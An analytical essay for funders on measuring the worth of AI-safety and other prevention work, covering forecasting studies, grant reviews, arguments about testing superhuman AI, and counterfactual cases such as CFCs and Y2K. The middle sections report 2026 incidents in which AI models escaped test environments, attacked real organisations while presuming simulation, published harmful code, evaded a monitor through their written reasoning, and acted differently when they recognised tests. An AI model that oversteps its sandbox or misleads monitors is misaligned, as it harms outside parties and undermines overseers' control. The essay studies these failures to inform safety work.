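The experts did better on all four. If the results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved very quickly. They are closer to a single observation, which would favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

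Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, on which such rules do well.

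The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast. This is a reason for funders to collect several independent estimates before making a large grant, at least for the steps that forecasters can predict.

The most important result for a funder is that forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions did not correlate significantly with their views about long-run risk, including extinction. A funder therefore can't use the scores so far to decide whether to believe the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

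One of the two estimates may still be better than the other, and forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions. Thirty-eight questions, many with unsurprising answers, are only a rough measure of skill. The next set resolves in 2030 and will be a better test. But most of those questions are also about how quickly things change, while the chance of extinction depends just as much on what goals AI systems develop and whether people could stop them.

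Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run, but not for the short run. They think this fits a familiar human weakness for seeking evidence that supports one's views when there is little risk of being embarrassed by events. The pattern alone can't show whether this explanation is right, because anyone who thinks the danger comes from AI systems far more powerful than today's should also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later.

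### Why the two camps stay apart

In spring 2023, the same institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. This was the project whose best short-term questions were expected to settle little of that disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

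One of the best questions was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find by 2030 that AI models had dangerous abilities, like copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close 5% of the disagreement. If each question closed 5% of the disagreement that remained, it would take 14 questions to halve it. The real number would be higher, because some of the answers would provide the same information.

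Near-term evidence helps so little because the groups agreed on much of what it would show. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a broad set of terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

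The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. Each assumption has historical support, and no result due by 2030 will show which one applies to AI.

Participants in both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. This is reasonable if the peers have seen new evidence, but it also means a group can become more or less confident mainly because its members are watching each other. The size of the gap between the groups shouldn't be taken as typical of experts, because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff had suggested some of the worried participants.

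A funder who plans to wait for the evidence before choosing between the two views will probably still be waiting in 2030.

### Forecasts after a surprising trial

Forecasters did respond when the trial of AI assistance for laboratory novices produced a clear result. Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The median superforecaster expected 8% of novices to complete the core tasks with only the internet and 16% to complete them with AI. The median virologist expected 30% and 40%. In the trial, 6.6% completed them with only the internet and 5.2% with AI, so the virologists, who knew most about laboratory work, were the furthest off.

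On Kahneman and Klein's account, a possible reason is that virologists get feedback on their own experiments and those of trained colleagues but rarely watch untrained people attempt the work with minimal instructions. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 9 raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved closer together. Some of this may have been conformity, because the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result.

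The 15 people who had best predicted the trial gave a median initial outbreak forecast of 0.18%, a little below the group's. But although all 15 had been right about the novices, the middle half of their outbreak forecasts ran from 0.01% to about 0.7%, a difference of more than 70-fold.

Forecasters had expected about five times as many novices to succeed with AI as actually did in the trial, and they responded by cutting their estimate of the risk of an outbreak by a third. That might be the right amount, since an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. The trial corrected their beliefs about how many novices would succeed, but they have had no such correction on how much that success affects the risk. Nobody will find out whether a third was right, because 2028 will most likely pass without such an outbreak whether the risk is 0.2% or 0.3%.

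### Judging research proposals

Funders of technical research have to choose projects by predicting which will be useful. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can make such choices, and also measured how well human researchers agree with each other. Because they could not find out which proposals would do most for safety, they treated the preferences of ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, as the correct answers.

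An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same problem was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68% only for judgements that researchers reported holding with strong confidence.

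Baig and colleagues built their final test from 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. That figure applies to relatively clear cases, whereas a funder's hardest choices are usually between proposals that look about equally good.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answers 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Fable 5 scored 48% when set to low reasoning effort. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

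The low scores could mean that AI models are bad at judging safety research. They could also mean that the researchers' preferences are largely personal taste, which the 53% agreement makes plausible. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little for a considered opinion. But even if they had spent longer, we wouldn't know whether the proposals they preferred make AI safer, and a model that scored 100% would have learned to predict ten people's opinions, including their mistakes.

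AI models do much better when experiments can correct them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes eight research tasks in which a model designs an experiment, sees the result and then designs the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score. Unlike a model working on these tasks, a funder choosing between safety proposals has no score that everyone accepts.

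Judgement can also be tested by comparing proposals with later work in the field. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had AI models write more than 90,000 proposals using only literature available in 2025, then checked how closely they matched what researchers published in 2026. The models predicted broad directions fairly well but did much worse on specific approaches. A funder would still need to know whether the field was working on the right problems, and a brilliant idea that everyone else ignored would score badly.

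### Looking back at old grants

Funders could correct more of their judgements by checking what became of their grants. Sempere (2021) did this for two early rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. In the second round, the fund gave $875,150 to 21 grantees after independent votes and discussion (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019).

Sempere spent a short time searching for public information about each grantee. Of the 23 grants he rated, worth $803,650, six had gone better than expected, five about as expected, three less well than hoped and three had failed. He found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. The share of grants that met or beat expectations was therefore between 48% and 74%, depending on those six. When he followed up some cases, he learned that grantees with few search results had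 sometimes produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 afterwards. Sempere rated this as better than expected, but noted that the videos' value probably depends on whether they produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society. Views are an output, and only weak evidence of any effect on the risk.

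One useful finding from the exercise was that grantees who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to perform much better. This is the sort of reliable clue that Kahneman and Klein say a person can learn from feedback, and a fund could test it on hundreds of later grants. Sempere points out a drawback of selecting grantees this way, which is that people have to work for free before anyone will pay them.

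Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already carried out such a review. This is understandable, because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and the reviewer might be wrong. For these reasons, Sempere kept his verdicts on individuals private, apart from two examples. He also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of conflicts of interest. Some of the fund's members saw the private version and found it at least somewhat useful. A more informative review would also follow up rejected applicants, since a fund can't learn which of them it should have funded by looking only at its grantees.

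### Paying forecasters to predict one another

For questions that won't resolve in time, researchers can use reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another group's answers. Suppose two groups estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, without talking to each other. Each forecaster in the first group is paid according to how close her answer is to the second group's median, and the second group is paid for predicting the first. If her answer is f and the other group's median is m, her penalty could be

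(f − m)²

so she should state her best guess of m. She knows that the other forecasters have similar evidence and every reason to think hard about it. Unless she has some special insight, her best guess of what they will conclude is what she concludes herself. The researcher can pay everyone within weeks, and a careless forecaster will lose money.

Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another group's forecast can reward shared error. Suppose both groups accept a mistaken argument that puts the risk at 20%. One forecaster spots the mistake and believes the true figure is 2%. If the other group stays at 20%, she is penalised 0.18² = 0.0324 for forecasting 2% and nothing for forecasting 20%. Even if she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the other group will also spot the mistake, her best forecast is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%. That forecast barely reflects her discovery, even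 though it was the most valuable information in the exercise.

Reciprocal scoring can still reveal when people misjudge other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the tournament participants most worried about AI expected others' long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. Such people would lose money under this scoring and might learn that their view is less common than they thought, but they could nevertheless be right about AI.

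A researcher can test the method on questions that resolve quickly, by paying some forecasters for accuracy and others for agreement and then comparing their errors. Good results would be reassuring, but they couldn't rule out a mistake about extinction that nearly everyone shares. Choosing groups with very different views would make a shared mistake less likely, but it would also give forecasters a reason to report the other group's view instead of their own. For example, a worried forecaster paid to match the sceptics in the 2023 project should answer 0.12%, whatever she believes.

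## Do small failures tell us about the large one?

People correct their beliefs about AI when they study a model's small failures. How much this helps a funder depends on whether the systems that fail today resemble the ones that could cause a catastrophe. If they do, a safeguard that stops today's failures is probably worth funding, but otherwise it could pass every test and still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

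### Before and After

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody can safely test a superhuman AI. Their online supplement to the book, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI development into Before, when no AI is able to kill everyone, and After, when one is. Researchers can test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After.

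Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it is powerful to trying out a co-worker as pretend dictator of your town before making him dictator of your country. The townspeople would be watching and could throw him out, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

A researcher might test her method by tricking a weaker AI into thinking it really could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this would test the method only on AIs dumb enough to be fooled. A powerful AI might also build successors whose minds work differently from any she has studied.

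*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) draws its examples from space probes. NASA could correct mistakes on the Viking 1 Mars lander by sending it new software, but a 1982 update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA lost it permanently. Another probe, Mars Observer, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked and built up during eleven months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA failed even though it knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes.

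He doesn't claim that weaker AIs teach us nothing. His claim is that they won't teach us enough.

### How much carries over

Many developers are more hopeful because they release models gradually. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that companies can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that failures vary in size and that people can learn from the smaller ones. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book describes reactor accidents and lost spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. It also argues that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost.

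One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay accepted that some mistakes would be final, but thought work on weaker AIs could substantially lower the chance of making one. Another pointed out that the dispute is about how much of that work will carry over to stronger ones, which stories about space probes can't settle. That seems right, because the stories show that careful people can fail at a task they can't repeat, but we can't use them to estimate how often safeguards for one AI model will work on a much stronger one. Lawfare's review of the book also treats what will happen before the first superhuman AI as an open question.

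Simply watching a safeguard succeed may not answer it either. Suppose a safeguard has worked on n generations of models in a row, and a funder began by treating every success rate as equally plausible. The chance that it works on the next generation is then

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

or 5/6 after four successes. But this assumes that the next generation is like the earlier ones. Suppose she gives even odds that the first AI able to overpower humanity will be like them in this respect, and thinks the safeguard has only a 10% chance of working if it isn't. Her overall estimate is

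0.5 × 5/6 + 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.47

Ten successes would raise this to 0.51, but no number of successes could raise it above 0.55. To be more confident than that, she needs evidence about whether the dangerous system will be like its predecessors.

### The incidents of summer 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January.

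The incidents fit what both sides would have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect tests to miss problems that appear under real conditions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Supporters of gradual release would expect early failures to be limited and to leave records that developers can study, which is also what happened. The incidents are therefore weak evidence for either side, and they involved models that were far from able to overpower humanity.

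The failures also went unnoticed for some time. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the January case. A later search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

### What the models were trying to do

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. By September, the company thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

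The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers reran the model from points in the saved record, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company found no attempt in any of the incidents to hide evidence or pursue a goal beyond the assigned exercise.

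An unreleased research model behaved better, immediately stopping its attack when it worked out that its target was real. But when researchers reran the model from that moment, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the first result was probably luck.

Researchers can rerun an AI model from the moment of a near miss many times and count how often each outcome occurs, which nobody can do with the Cuban missile crisis. This gives precursor analysts one of the probabilities they need, but it may not apply to the next model. Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, backed off in about 14% of reruns from the same point, while most of the other models Anthropic tried never did.

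### Which safeguards would have worked

The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because those filters would have interfered with a hacking test. Anthropic later applied the filters to the records of the first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three.

Another safeguard failed in a more revealing way. One of Anthropic's monitors uses an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, to read records afterwards and flag dangerous actions. It flagged about half of the actions in an attack by Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1% of those by Mythos 5, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing was real. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions.

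A monitor that caught one model missed a later one, which is a small version of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. But researchers found out why and identified a likely remedy within weeks. They could do so because they had a record of the failure and time to study it.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the first changes. The company now has live monitors that stop a test if a model probes the boundaries of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also set conditions that outside partners must meet before testing unreleased models without the usual filters, and its pre-release tests now include scenarios based on the incidents. METR is investigating independently, with access to staff and records.

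Anthropic also looked for causes in training. It had made two versions of Mythos 5 before release. It trained one on tasks that couldn't properly be done, rewarding it only if it accepted failure. The other didn't get this training and did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable.

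After the incidents, researchers tested the decision to leave out these exercises by giving a wider set of them to a copy of the model from midway through training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released model scored 4.1. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake, though it hasn't found a single root cause. This is the best evidence from the incidents for learning from small failures, because the failure led researchers to a specific training choice whose effect they could measure.

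Evidence that the newer models are safer is harder to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated version of the security exercise and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Most of this fall may only reflect that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, since four models from before it scored between 21% and 39%. A test of how often models tried to break out of a simulated environment gave clearer signs of progress. The rate fell from 59% for Mythos 5 to 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1, while every earlier model in the comparison had scored 26% or more.

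The newer models might also have behaved better because they recognised the tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident with Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether later models did better because of better training or because they knew they were being tested.

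In Anthropic's simulated exercise, recognising the test seems to have had the opposite effect. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. Such a model might be harmless in a real setting, or it might mistake a real setting for a fake one, as Mythos 5 did. Bob's trial as pretend dictator has the same weakness, because we can't assume he will act the same way once the power is real.

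### How people react to a lucky escape

Even if small failures contain useful lessons, people may draw the wrong ones. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied how people react to near misses with natural hazards, where only luck prevented a disaster. They compared people who had experienced a near miss with people who hadn't.

In the first of two studies, participants decided how much flood insurance to buy. Newswise reports that those who had escaped flood damage by luck bought less insurance than the others, and some bought none. In the second study, people who had escaped a disaster by chance were less willing to evacuate when a hurricane threatened. Members of the public and professional risk experts made the same error in both studies, so expertise doesn't reliably protect against it.

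A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters they avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. A homeowner whose house survives a mudslide may conclude that its location is safe. If she learns that only a chance arrangement of trees saved it, she is more likely to take precautions. Dillon thinks that near misses change how dangerous a hazard feels more than how likely people think it is. A later paper by the same three researchers, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), also found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

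Other researchers have found that people become more cautious after a near miss. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students played a computer game. In each of 400 rounds, players chose a house in one of three villages. One village was always safe. In another, a disaster struck in about 1% of rounds and hit 90% of the houses. In the third, disasters struck in about 10% of rounds but hit only 9% of the houses, so any one house in either risky village had a 0.9% chance of being hit each round. When a disaster hit neighbouring houses but spared their own, players became slightly more likely to move somewhere safer. A direct hit had a much larger effect.

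These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Dillon and colleagues. The game marked the destroyed houses in black on a map and displayed the exact odds throughout, so a near miss looked like a disaster that almost happened. Students playing for a few dollars may also react differently from people deciding whether to leave home.

Evidence from real storms is mixed. de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 Florida residents as the hurricane approached in 2019, and 255 of the same households several months after it missed the state. People were less worried about flooding the second time. This doesn't show complacency, because worry should fall once a storm has gone, and the researchers had no measurement from before the threat. Dillon also describes a study of South Carolina in 1996, where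 an unnecessary evacuation for one hurricane had little influence on whether people left for the next.

AI companies could become either more or less cautious after their near misses. Anthropic's first account of its incidents emphasised a configuration error, which makes the danger look easy to remove. The research model stopped, which could also have been reassuring if reruns hadn't shown that it usually carried on. Dillon's evidence suggests that publishing figures like these should make people more cautious, because they show how close an event came to ending badly. But the people in these studies were protecting themselves from floods and storms, and nobody knows whether companies under pressure to release a new model would respond the same way.

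### Observations that would show lessons carry over

A developer can test whether a safeguard carries over to a stronger model by choosing it on a weaker one, writing down how well she expects it to work on the stronger one, and then applying it there unchanged. If a monitor catches 90% of staged attacks by the weaker model and 88% by the stronger, that is good evidence that it carries over between those two. If she adjusts the monitor after seeing the stronger model's attacks, she has shown only that she can repair it afterwards, which wouldn't help with a failure that kills everyone.

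She should also try larger gaps between models. Suppose a safeguard keeps 90% of its effectiveness from one generation to the next. If she chose it five generations before the dangerous system, it would keep

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59% of its original effectiveness. If she could rebuild and test it at every generation, it would lose only 10% at the last step. This is the best argument for gradual releases. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the last step is different, however small the increase in ability, because it gives the AI a real chance to take over.

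Companies could gather evidence about that last step by checking whether models behave the same way when they think a situation is real as when they think it is a test. They could compare results from simulations with carefully monitored real use. If the difference shrank as models became more capable, Bob's trial would look more informative, and the funder in the earlier example could raise her even odds that the dangerous system will be like its predecessors. If stronger models instead behaved well in recognisable tests and worse elsewhere, she should lower those odds, even if their test scores kept improving.

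Improvements on problems that nobody was training against would also be encouraging. Anthropic may have seen one in biased reasoning, which it had not been tracking closely before the incidents. When it later measured the problem, average scores had fallen from about 4 for Mythos 5 to 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. The company thinks broader changes to its training caused the drop. This is better evidence than an improved score on a test developers were trying to pass, though the scores still came from simulations.

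A funder can build such a check into a grant. She could pay one team to design a monitor using today's models and submit the finished monitor with a predicted detection rate. She could then reserve part of the budget for an independent team to test it on a model released a year later.

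## Can a programme be credited with a disaster that did not happen?

Suppose companies run AI systems much more capable than today's under monitors that funders paid for, and no catastrophe follows. The funders will say that the monitors worked, and sceptics will say that the danger was never real. The outcome fits both explanations.

What someone should conclude from a safe outcome depends on what she already thought of the precautions. Say she gives even odds that a danger is real. If it is, she puts the chance of disaster at 80% without good precautions and 10% with them. If it isn't, there is no chance of disaster. When no disaster comes and she trusts the precautions, her belief that the danger was real should fall only slightly, from 50% to

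(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

If she thinks the precautions were useless, it should fall to 17%.

The preparedness paradox is the mistake of lowering one's belief that far when the precautions did work. People see little damage, forget that preparation limited it, and decide that the danger was exaggerated. This makes prevention hard to fund, because a successful programme removes the most visible reason to keep paying for it. It may also make people careless. *Perception of the threat of War in Israel* suggests that the Iron Dome missile defence system may have reassured Israelis, who had come to see rockets as less of a personal risk. Civilians died or were hurt in the Gaza conflicts of 2009, 2012 and 2014 after ignoring safety instructions. (Iron Dome entered service only in 2011, so it can't explain the first of these.)

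The opposite mistake is to credit a useless programme with preventing a disaster that was never coming. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, points out that officials who order expensive precautions take little personal risk, since they can always credit their own work when nothing goes wrong. An official who argues against the precautions gains little if she is right and is blamed if she is wrong.

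To tell whether a programme prevented a disaster or was not needed, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the programme. People have done this for several averted disasters, with very different methods and mixed results.

### Modelling the world without a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit production of these gases. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which nobody had regulated CFCs.

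In that simulation, 17% of the world's 1980 ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By then, fair skin at northern mid-latitudes burns in about five minutes of midday summer sun, instead of about fifteen, and the ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA has increased by about 550%.

Several lines of evidence support the model's chemistry. Researchers had run the same model on past decades, using the real history of emissions, and its ozone and chlorine levels agreed well with measurements. A simpler model gave similar results for the unregulated world. Scientists had also observed the most important reactions destroying ozone over Antarctica every spring. In the simulation, those reactions spread to the tropics in the 2050s, which goes beyond anything observed but applies a known process to new conditions.

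How much CFC companies would have made is far less certain. Newman and colleagues assumed that production would grow by 3% a year from 1974, which is cautious compared with the 12–17% growth of earlier years. An older study had used about 7%. By 2020, production would be

1.03⁴⁶ ≈ 3.9 times the 1974 level, or 1.07⁴⁶ ≈ 22 times

depending on which rate is right. Newman and colleagues say that nobody can predict how high CFC levels would have gone, and offer the simulation partly as a range of levels to choose from. A reader who thinks that companies would have stopped earlier can look up the damage at a lower level. Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021) describes a later study whose worst case has the ozone layer collapsing by 2040.

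The simulation also leaves out any response to the 1974 warning, so the damage it shows was avoided by the research, the public reaction, the new substitutes and the treaty together. The treaty's own share is smaller, because consumers and companies might have cut back somewhat without it. (Dividing credit between the people who pushed for a law is a separate problem.) Even so, the model gives strong evidence that uncontrolled growth in CFCs would have been disastrous, and most prevention programmes lack evidence that strong.

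### Comparing places that prepared more and less

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily to fix them before 2000. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000) reports the US government's estimate of $100 billion spent in the US and another $100 billion elsewhere, while Quiggin cites a worldwide figure of up to $500 billion. Only minor problems occurred on January 1, 2000.

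Some countries had done much less than others. Italy's official body on the millennium bug first met in February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Neither country had serious trouble, nor did the many small businesses that had made few repairs. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted and that it would have been better to fix all but a few critical systems only when they broke.

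Quiggin thinks this was already clear by mid-1999. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year by then, so their computers were handling the new dates. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implies almost twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero. That is a sensible estimate but not a safe upper limit, because by the rule of three, a year with no failures is compatible with an expected number of up to three failures that year, and so with five or six the year after.

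Defenders of the repairs credit them for the same quiet night. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, is subtitled "Crisis Averted". The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said that the failures could have been catastrophic without the work, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Some failures still occurred, including delayed Medicare payments, faults in some cities' emergency phone systems and a degraded spy satellite system. In surveys before the date, over 70% of companies said they had already had glitches, but the public noticed almost none of them. This could mean either that the bug was widespread or that it was easy to fix.

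The two sides also disagree about why Italy escaped. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology. Quiggin replies that this explanation is absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used, and that countries with older machines should have suffered most. Down To Earth objects that sceptics ignore the software patches. If suppliers fixed programs that the whole world used, Italy benefited from repairs it hadn't paid for.

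Such sharing can make a comparison between countries understate the effect of repairs. Suppose that without any repairs each country would have had 100 serious failures. Shared patches prevent 90 everywhere, and local checking prevents 9 of the remaining 10. A country that checks has one failure and a country that doesn't has ten. An evaluator comparing them would credit the repairs with preventing nine failures, when they prevented 99 in the country that checks.

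The Italian case is therefore good evidence that much of the extra local checking was unnecessary, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. For a funder deciding whether to pay for more of the same work, knowing the value of extra effort is often more useful than knowing the value of all the repairs.

Defenders also pointed to corporate spending. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) quotes Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee, as saying that company boards would never have allowed so much unnecessary spending. But executives faced the same lopsided incentives as officials, plus the threat of lawsuits, so their spending isn't independent proof that the work was needed.

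A better test was available at the time. Engineers could copy an unrepaired system, set the copy's clock to 2000 and see what broke. *Y2K successful practice for AI alignment*, a post that treats the repairs as a model for AI safety, lists testing among the things that revealed the danger. If governments had run this test on a random sample of systems and recorded how serious each failure would have been, we could now estimate what the repairs prevented. Quiggin found no serious evaluation of the policy. Australia's programme cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the official account of it was 17 pages long and didn't compare costs with benefits.

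### Counting the hazards removed

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and American officials feared that terrorists or hostile states would get some of them. The Nunn-Lugar programme kept a running count of what it dismantled. DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), from the Pentagon agency that ran the programme, includes these figures:

| Hazard | Number around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
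|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |

The agency reported reaching 82% of its target for warheads, but that was only 57% of the original number of warheads. These figures are still unusually good for a prevention programme, because inspectors can check that a missile is gone and nuclear warheads are clearly dangerous.

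To get from warheads to attacks prevented, an evaluator needs two more numbers:

attacks prevented = warheads removed × chance that each would have been stolen × chance that a stolen one would have been used

Open Philanthropy quotes two warnings from the time. The defence scholar Ash Carter and his colleagues wrote that losing even a hundredth of one percent of the stockpile could be disastrous. Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their weapons, as many as 250 could be loose. Neither was a forecast, but they illustrate how wide the range of possible loss rates is. If one stolen warhead in ten would have been used, then for the same 7,616 warheads, a loss rate of 0.01% gives 7,616 × 0.0001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08 attacks prevented, and a rate of 1% gives about 7.6.

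The chance of theft also varied, since a warhead in a guarded silo was probably harder to steal than one in a poorly run depot. Russia might also have dismantled some old weapons without American money. The warhead count leaves out the Soviet Union's 600 tonnes of nuclear material, which thieves might have found easier to move. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* notes that Congress had questions about the metrics for measuring progress.

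The count is most convincing where it reached zero. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all their nuclear weapons with the programme's help, so they have none left to lose. We can therefore be fairly confident that the programme reduced the danger, even though nobody can say whether it prevented an attack.

### Measuring smaller and more frequent events

Terrorist attacks happen often enough for statisticians to look for a change after a new policy. In an interrupted time series, they estimate the pattern of attacks before the policy and check whether later numbers depart from it. Because this compares two periods in the same place, it doesn't require an unaffected country like Italy, but something else that changed at the same time could have caused the difference.

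*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found 354 that seemed to include an evaluation. Only seven of these evaluated counter-terrorism measures with at least moderate rigour.

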